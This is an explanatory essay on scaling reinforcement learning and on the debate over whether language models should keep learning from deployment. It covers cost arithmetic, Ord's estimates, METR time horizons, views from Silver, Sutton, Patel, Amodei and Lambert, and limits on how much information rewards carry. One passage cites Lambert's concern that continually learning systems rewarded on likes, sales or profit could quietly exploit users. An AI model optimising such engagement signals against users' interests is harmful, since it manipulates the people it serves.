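# Learning from deployment experience as a way to scale AI beyond fixed reinforcement learning runs

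## How language models are trained now, and why gains from reinforcement learning may slow

Learning from deployment experience means improving an AI model after release, using what it does for real users or in real environments and what happens as a result. Most language models do not learn this way. Developers train a model, fix its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) and release it. The weights then stay the same until the developer trains a new version. One economic argument for changing this is that reinforcement learning, the stage of training behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, was very cheap to expand at first but no longer is for some developers.

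### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and release

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The average prediction error is called the pretraining loss. Pretraining gives the model a great deal of knowledge, but it trains the model only to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a hard maths problem is often a wrong answer.

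Reinforcement learning works on outcomes instead. The model attempts a task, and one complete attempt, from the first action to the outcome, is a rollout. A number called the reward then records how good the outcome was. In the version that now dominates coding and mathematics the reward is verifiable, meaning that an automatic check computes it: a test suite for a program, a known answer for an equation. The learning rule, the policy gradient, fits in one line:

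$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, τ for a rollout, π(τ) for the probability that the model produces that rollout, R(τ) for its reward, b for a baseline (roughly, the expected reward) and J for the average reward. The left side is the direction in which to move the weights. The update makes a rollout more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Training doesn't require examples of correct solutions, so the model can learn methods that no human wrote down. However, it has to succeed sometimes on its own, or there is nothing to reinforce.

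Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, estimates the baseline by having the model attempt the same task many times and averaging the rewards. Each rollout's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries a programming task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and they need replayable environments, which they can reset to the same starting point for each attempt. A programming task with a test suite can be repeated this way, but a real conversation with a customer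 cannot.

When the run ends, the developer picks a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), tests it and releases it. Training that ends before release is called a fixed training run. The released model can still adapt to its current input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user's correction affects the rest of that conversation.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap to expand

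Suppose pretraining costs 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning costs 1. Each row below multiplies the reinforcement learning by ten.

| Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining | Total compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total training cost by 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

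*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that performance follows an S-curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling is hard to predict from results below it. When the researchers fitted a power law, the usual curve for pretraining, to results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual score of 1.0, but the real curve flattened near 0.65. Later work treats the steep middle as a straight line, with a fixed gain for each tenfold increase in compute. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute used in most training runs, and both the S-curve and the straight line fit the observed range almost perfectly. Extrapolation was highly reliable in maths up to about twice the observed compute, and less reliable in coding and planning.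 The debate over the future of reinforcement learning concerns much larger increases, of ten thousand times or more.

The slope also depends on the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss score higher after reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens gain more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are thus partly complements, so a developer whose reinforcement learning has become expensive can get more from it by doing more pretraining.

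Developers have to pay for tasks as well as compute. Pretraining data came from the internet, but someone has to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch, as Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. They put the price of a replica website for training agents at about $20,000 and say that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Turning existing work into tasks is cheaper, but most of the material goes unused. One automated pipeline started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Harder tasks also tend to need more rollouts each, because successes are rarer.

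### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord made the best-known case that the period when reinforcement learning improved models with relatively little compute is ending. He compared using more compute for reinforcement learning before release with using more for inference, which means running the finished model for longer on each problem. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

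No laboratory had published that ratio, so Ord estimated it from charts. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers), it published two graphs of the model's score on AIME, a school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. Half the slope on a logarithmic axis means twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so a gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The exact percentages give a factor closer to 4,000, so 10,000 is best read as a round number.

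Ord checked the estimate in two ways. First, a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning, which fits the estimate well. Second, he compared how many tokens models needed to reach the same score. With about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, o3 needed about a third as many tokens, as the ratio predicts. GPT-5 shows the same advantage over o3, but Ord inferred GPT-5's extra training from this pattern, so the comparison cannot also be used to confirm the pattern.

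Ord then extended the estimate to pretraining, where it is less certain. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that inference must grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, which means a millionfold increase. He thinks the industry had already made roughly one such increase by late 2025, and that this at most doubled the total cost of training because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. A second would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expected that scaling reinforcement learning another 10 or 100 times might bring another jump or two, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

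Ord also worries about the cost of running the models after training. In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added something like 1% to the cost of training, but most of the improvement came from letting the model produce about 30 times as much text. Developers pay for that extra text every time the model is used, whereas they pay for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts much of Ord's argument, including that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It doubts Ord's figure of 10,000 because Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. Ord's paper partly answers the objection about the axes by also reproducing a version of the o1 chart with relative compute marked, but the shortage of data remains.

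A more damaging objection is that the slope is not constant. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer training recipe, ScaleRL, had a slope more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable benchmarks. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over. But the estimate is extremely sensitive to the slope, and doubling it would cut the required increase in compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny share of the budget, and that methods and tasks have probably improved since. A better algorithm gains more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, but the arithmetic in the table still holds. Once the two stages are equal, the next tenfold increase brings total training compute to 5.5 times its previous level.

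Epoch AI argues that high inference costs do not last. It roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 reached a similar score with about 5 million tokens, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to be more brittle in other work.

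### Where things stood in late 2026

At different times, developers reached the part of the table where another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning greatly raises total compute. In July 2025 xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the model had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But in January 2026 Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute for post-training (everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning) as for pretraining, and that Google had used less than that for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of Qwen's post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in it would raise total compute by only about 43%. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from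 post-training alone.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with its own AI models, seems to have used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5, from February 2026, than was used to pretrain its base model. The marketing firm Digital Applied reports this, and adds that scores on Cursor's internal benchmark were still rising with no sign of a plateau. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, the model took reinforcement learning 20 times further than its predecessor, on the same pretrained model. The compute comparison is second-hand and covers post-training as a whole, so it does not quite establish that reinforcement learning alone used more compute than pretraining. For the next version, Cursor also worked on the base model. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes further pretraining the open model Kimi K2.5 on code before large-scale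 reinforcement learning, and reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results afterwards.

If the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 came from reinforcement learning that took little compute, progress should have slowed once further gains took more. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It used a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. It doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, according to the original estimate cited in METR (2026), but about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025.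 The forecast's best guess was that the doubling time would return to 7 months.

No clear sign of a slowdown had appeared by November 2026. METR's page on time horizons, last updated in May, still reported no evidence that the exponential growth was slowing, though it warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. After METR added tasks that would take people far longer, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that capabilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of them as still growing exponentially.

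METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons look solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so growth across that range came easily. Public models are now well beyond that range, which makes the continued pace of growth harder to dismiss.

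It is much less clear how far the pace extends to other work. METR's tasks with checkable answers are the kind best suited to reinforcement learning. Results were weaker on work that called for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the two companies saw in their own work.

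The absence of a slowdown also does not prove that scaling reinforcement learning is still worthwhile. Ord had allowed for another jump or two, and part of the gain could come from longer inference or renewed pretraining. AI models also do a growing share of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Outsiders cannot easily check how much each factor contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

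## The case for learning from experience, and the case that it is unnecessary

If more reinforcement learning before release becomes too expensive, developers could seek further gains by training models on their experience after release. Some researchers think this will be necessary because no model can learn everything it needs before release. Others expect that sufficiently varied training will produce models that can learn a new job from the information in their context, so their weights will never need to change during use.

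### Silver and Sutton's argument

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the best-known case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and that progress from imitating it is slowing. New theorems and scientific discoveries are not in that data. Synthetic data doesn't solve the problem if a fixed procedure generates it, because an improving model soon outgrows the procedure. The data has to improve along with the model, and Silver and Sutton think data from experience does this naturally, because a stronger agent gets further and meets harder situations.

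"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses as its main example AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. People therefore wrote roughly a thousandth of the proofs it learned from.

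AlphaProof is good evidence that learning from experience can take a system beyond what human data alone allows. It is weaker evidence about learning from deployment, because a proof checker returns an exact result immediately and allows unlimited attempts. The reinforcement learning that developers already do before release works in much the same way. Someone could accept all of Silver and Sutton's points about data and still conclude that developers just need more and better replayable environments.

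Their proposal goes beyond a fixed training run because it describes future agents that would each have one long stream of experience. Today's models mostly handle short exchanges and carry little over from one to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could track sleep and exercise for months, and recommend something that brings no benefit this week but helps later. The agents would also act on the world directly, by operating software as people do, running code or controlling laboratory equipment.

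The agent's rewards would come from the consequences of its actions. In much current training, a human rater judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton would prefer, for example, to judge a cake recipe by asking someone who ate the cake rather than an expert who read the recipe. To keep the agent steerable, they suggest a separate network that turns measurements into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust the combination over time based on how satisfied the user reports being.

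Finally, the agent could learn its own ways of reasoning instead of copying human ones, and build a model of the world that predicts the effects of its actions. Silver and Sutton point out that a system trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world, and an agent that only imitates human reasoning cannot do this.

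In a footnote, Silver and Sutton define reinforcement learning as adapting by trial and error to achieve a goal, whether the adaptation happens in the weights or in context. This complicates the debate because, by that definition, a model with fixed weights that keeps months of feedback in its input is already learning from experience.

### A world too big for any model

Sutton has since taken a stricter position. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he treats fixed weights as the central defect of language models. Models form new concepts in their weights during training, and he wants this to continue during use. He gave the interview with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

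Their reason is the big world hypothesis. In the version Javed presented at Amii, an Alberta research institute, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best policy, or rule for choosing actions (*AI Seminar Series 2023*, 2023). The world is this large partly because it contains many other agents. For example, Sutton cares what his listeners are thinking, and he could not learn that from a simulator.

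Any model is therefore a rough approximation. An agent can do better by fitting its model to the part of the world it is currently in, and refitting when it moves. This gives the agent a reason to keep learning even if the world never changes.

Larger models may not solve the problem, because more compute also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point in its summary of the hypothesis, and *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) offers a formal version meant to hold for an agent of any capacity.

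The interviewers gave self-driving cars as a counterexample, since some companies train them mostly in simulation. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep finding and fixing the places where the simulator differed from the road. He accepts the use of simulators, but wants the agent to build its own and correct it from experience.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the rival "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that large models trained on different data converge on the same representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained on a wide enough range of simulated worlds should be able to act in the real one without further learning.

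Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, apply the big world hypothesis to deployed systems. They describe an agent by its learning rule, σ, which maps everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over policies. An agent stops learning when σ settles on one policy for good, and a problem is a continual learning problem if the best agents never stop learning. They argue that this is true of any deployment where the best policy is out of reach and the agent still receives a reliable reward after release. They accept that some systems don't qualify, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so has nothing left to learn.

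They list four sources of change after release:

- **The agent's own actions.** A recommender system that keeps suggesting the same kind of content changes what its users like.
- **Outside conditions.** Seasons, markets and regulations change, and hardware wears out.
- **Goals.** The people responsible for the system revise what they want from it.
- **Novelty.** The agent meets situations that its training never included.

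One experiment uses a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning continues to perform well.

The argument is convincing that conditions change, but less convincing about how quickly a model has to respond. Behdin and colleagues grant that periodic retraining is a legitimate form of continual learning, but object that people decide when and how it happens and that performance declines in between. A language model's developer may replace it every few months anyway. How much users lose between replacements is an empirical question that the example of a rusting pendulum doesn't settle.

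### What the laboratories throw away

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, makes a more economic argument. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), he estimates that laboratories use 30–50% of their compute to run models for users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. Yet this work provides the most useful information: what organisations use a model for, how they work, and which mistakes it makes there. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more classroom case studies but never an internship.

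Patel thinks models can learn many skills only in deployment, because developers cannot build a replayable environment for starting a company or winning an election. A model would have to learn these skills from a few slow and ambiguous attempts.

Patel acknowledges the main weakness in his proposal, which is that models learn quickly from what is in their context but need far more data to update their weights. Products that already learn from use get around this by teaching one model the same thing with data from millions of users. A single session may contain plenty for a human to learn from, but not enough to train a better model. Patel suggests possible solutions, including self-distillation and having the model rehearse in simulations it builds itself, though he calls the second speculative.

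His forecast for the end of 2027 assumes that a method like this works. By then, he suggests, a model may be able to work alongside someone for a full week. The user would give the week's work a thumbs up or thumbs down, and after a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the deployed model had learned. Each round would make the model competent at work similar to what it could already do, so its abilities would spread from tasks with verifiable rewards to other tasks. Most improvement would then come from deployment, and every user would benefit from what the model had learned with other users.

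This timetable is faster than Patel's earlier one. In June 2025, his median date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human was 2032. But the 2027 scenario also requires less, since the model could learn more slowly than a person and compensate by working for a great many people at once. Reinforcement learning before release is still necessary in this scenario, because it makes the model competent enough to get useful experience.

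Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel something similar in November 2025. He argued that the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, had misled people into imagining a finished mind that can already do every job. Humans, he said, have a foundation of skills but lack most knowledge and learn it as they go. He pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who becomes a programmer or a doctor through a period of trial and error on the job.

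Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and pooled what they knew, the result would in effect be superintelligent, even if the model never improved its own software. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but would not say how rapid. His proposal also depends on a system that generalises reliably, which he said nobody yet knows how to build. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", so his views give little support to the idea that training today's models on their users' sessions would be enough.

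### The case that context is enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026) that AI might not need to learn on the job in this sense.

The first argument is that broad training generalises. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of text, and it did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and developed general abilities. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could roughly continue the pattern, though nobody had trained it to. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same transition, from mathematics competitions to code to many other tasks.

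In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, there is no point in paying for environments that teach them to use Excel. Amodei replied that developers want enough variety in these environments for the model to become good at tasks it has never practised, and are not trying to cover every skill.

The second part is that a model can learn a great deal within its context. Amodei places in-context learning between human short-term and long-term learning, and says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model reads it into its context and starts work. He says unfamiliarity with the codebase ranks low among the complaints he sees about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He also says broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough"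 for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he is not certain.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a programmer needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record. He has tried for years to get language models to pick the best clips from his interviews. Their work is about seven out of ten in quality, and he can't help them improve as he would an employee.

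Amodei's solution is to lengthen contexts, which he considers an engineering problem. He suggested that models get worse with very long inputs partly because developers train them on shorter ones. Patel later took this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks do not carry over to long ones, though he said he might be reading too much into it.

The two also disagree about how fast context lengths are growing. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* states that they have been growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. Patel told Amodei that they had hardly grown in about two years, after rising from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023. The million tokens Amodei mentioned is only an eightfold increase over 128,000, so Epoch AI's figure presumably comes from other models or another period.

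If a million tokens cover one working week, a model would need a context of roughly 26 million tokens to hold six months on the job. It would also have to store an internal record of everything in that context. Patel puts this record at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024. At that rate, six months would take up about 8 terabytes for a single worker, roughly 60 times the size of the model's weights. Newer designs can store much less per token, so this is an engineering problem rather than a fixed limit.

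Patel thinks that storing everything is the wrong goal. By his calculation, training leaves about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token the model reads, 35 million times less than the model stores for each token in its context. He believes this compression turns details into general understanding. He may be right, but his evidence is an analogy with human memory.

A model can also write notes for itself and read them in the next session, which takes far less space than keeping everything. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through a line of beginners, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. The comparison works well for skills that are hard to put into words, but less well for office jobs, where much of what a new employee learns is who decides what and where the files are.

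*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* makes a more basic objection to relying on context. In-context learning can only choose among the ideas the trained model can represent. If a job requires an idea outside that range, a longer context will not supply it. The logic is sound, but nobody knows how often real jobs require such ideas.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts the importance of continual learning. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (June 2025), he argued that updating models from use would require a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. Meanwhile, developers would release checkpoints from ever-longer reinforcement learning runs, and the frequent improvements would feel like continual learning to users. Features that let a model look up past conversations and corrections would provide much of the remaining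 benefit.

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), Lambert went further and wrote that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the current path of AI progress. He expected someone to solve it eventually, but in a new type of AI rather than by refining today's language models.

Lambert is also unsure whether continual learning is desirable. Social media feeds already learn continually from their users, and he thinks a far more capable system learning from private conversations could be much worse. The same concern applies to Silver and Sutton's proposal, because their long list of possible rewards includes likes, sales and profit. They suggest correcting a bad reward when people show signs of concern, but users of a feed often keep scrolling without complaint, so those signs may not appear.

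Amodei and Lambert mainly argue that AI can be very useful, and keep improving, without learning from deployment. Even if they are right, developers could still gain a lot from deployment experience. Whatever a model learns in one customer's context stays there unless someone moves it into a shared memory or the weights. If reinforcement learning before release is getting more expensive, developers have a reason to collect those lessons even when no single job requires it. Amodei seems to see some value in this too. He said Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

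### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers who have thought about the question disagree. In a small survey from 2026, ten people replied, most of them AI safety researchers, and one asked for their answers not to appear. Seven gave a probability that continually learning agents will be widespread within three years. Five of them put it below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. But four of the six who answered thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be such an agent, and three of those four put the chance above 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do most of the world's full-time jobs, or the work that earns more than half of all wages. On each forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart, a spread that is more informative than any average of so few answers.

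Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Amodei's position depends on skills transferring to work that a model has never practised. A laboratory could test this by leaving one profession out of training, steadily adding other kinds of tasks, and checking whether the model's performance in that profession keeps rising.

Existing results, such as those in computer use, do not settle this. Amodei said scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, rose from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. Patel considers progress in computer use slow for something so easy to check, and attributes this to a shortage of replayable websites. But developers were buying replica websites during the same period, so the higher scores could equally reflect practice on similar tasks or transfer from other tasks.

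A developer could test whether longer context can substitute for changing a model's weights by giving two copies of the model the same six months of work for one employer. Both copies would have access to the full record of that work, but only one would train on it. If the copy with fixed weights kept pace with a human employee at a price the employer would pay, Patel would be wrong about that job. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while the other copy kept improving, longer context would not be a substitute for changing the weights.

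A developer could test the big world argument by keeping an old checkpoint running and giving it newly arrived work of the same difficulty every month. If its success rate fell sharply within a few months, that would support Behdin and colleagues, and releasing a new model two or three times a year would be too slow. If the rate barely changed, ordinary releases would be keeping up well enough, and the case for continual updates would depend on the new skills a model could gain from its work.

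## How much training signal deployment could supply

Deployment already produces more rollouts than developers could easily train on. But many sessions end with no clear sign of whether the work was good, so how much a model could learn from them depends on more than their number.

### Tokens served and compute spent

Google was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across its platforms by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). That figure very likely includes both input and output tokens. If Google's models process eight input tokens for every one they generate, they generate about 130 million tokens a second, or 11 trillion a day. For comparison, Meta pretrained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. For all providers together, Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 5 billion input and output tokens a second, growing roughly tenfold a year.

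Growth continued into the autumn. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through the API that other companies' software uses to call Google's models rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

Much of Google's total probably consists of short search summaries, which teach a model little about long tasks. Professional use is much heavier per person. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day.

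Patel's estimate that laboratories spend 30–50% of their compute on inference fits the two largest American startups in 2025. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) that year, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For three other companies, Epoch AI has published spending figures, from which the last column follows:

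| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The Anthropic row is based on press reports, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The two Chinese companies published their figures when they went public. Anthropic has since filed to go public too. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, of which less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. That puts Anthropic near the bottom of Patel's range or below it. But the bill is growing fast, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and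 infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

These shares are not strictly comparable because cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for that compute, but OpenAI did not before 2026.

Even the lower shares are large compared with the compute used for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took about 10% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. If Anthropic was in the same range in 2025, it spent roughly three to seven times as much on running models for users as on final training runs.

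### What the developer still pays for

Generating rollouts is a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning. Deployment already produces them, and customers often pay for them. In the figures behind the table, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and $2.7 billion of inference costs in 2025. Users on free plans pay nothing, but the developer would run the model for them anyway, so saving their rollouts adds little cost.

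The developer still has to store the sessions, remove personal information, work out which sessions went well, and run the training, which means processing every token again to calculate the weight changes. It also has to test the updated model before releasing it.

Stored sessions also go out of date. They are on-policy, meaning generated by the same version of the model that is being updated, only until the first update changes the weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that training worked best when it ran no more than eight updates ahead of the model generating rollouts. Its longest run made 7,400 updates. A developer that saved a month of sessions and trained on them for thousands of updates would far exceed that limit, and would have to correct for the mismatch or discard old sessions.

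A user's request also doesn't come with the repeated attempts that GRPO compares, since the user normally sees only one answer. The developer must then estimate the expected reward some other way, or spend compute on extra attempts that users didn't ask for and won't judge.

### How much a verdict can teach

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) distinguishes how much text a model produces from how much it can learn. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a lot can largely predict the next token, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training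 data and also gets about 3 bits.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one result. If it passes with probability p, the average information in that result is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout, however long the rollout is, and it reaches that maximum when the probability of success, p, is 50%. A 10,000-token attempt at a maths problem therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. A million-token agent task yields at most a millionth of a bit per token, about three million times less than pretraining.

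The formula also shows why popular products may provide little information per verdict. At a 99% success rate, a result carries only 0.08 bits, because it is almost never a surprise. Results would be most informative at a 50% success rate, but customers are unlikely to keep paying for an agent that fails half the time.

Code completion is an exception, because ignoring a bad suggestion takes the user very little effort. Cursor's completion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast, and learns from which edits users accept. For illustration, if there were 400 million accept-or-reject outcomes a day and users accepted 25%, each outcome would carry about 0.81 bits, and the day's total would be about 325 million bits, or 40 megabytes. This is an upper bound because it assumes that the outcomes are independent and that nothing in the surrounding code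 helps predict them.

If pretraining supplies 3 bits per token, 40 megabytes of deployment feedback a day carries as much information as pretraining on about 108 million tokens. At that rate, matching the information in Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take about 380 years.

Suppose instead that a million users each give an agent a week of work and then a thumbs up or thumbs down. Their verdicts would supply at most 125 kilobytes of information a week, less than 1/2,000 of what the code completions supply in that time. If each agent writes a million tokens per working day, each verdict would cover about five million tokens and wouldn't show which of the week's decisions led to it.

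The 380-year comparison makes accept-or-reject feedback look worse than it is. The figures above limit how much a model could learn from the reward, but as Ord points out, they do not measure how useful that information is. Much of the information in internet text concerns details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas whether a task succeeded is nearly always relevant to doing that task. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel adds that a narrow signal can even be an advantage, because it changes the model only as much as the outcome requires and so overwrites less of what the model already knows.

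The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail rewards. A reward with partial credit can carry more, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. A 50-token written correction can carry far more, about 150 bits at the pretraining rate. If a million users each wrote one such correction a week, they would supply about 19 megabytes a week, 150 times the limit for one pass-or-fail verdict from each of them. Error messages and failed tests during a session add more, and a user who rewrites the model's work supplies an example of what the model should have produced.

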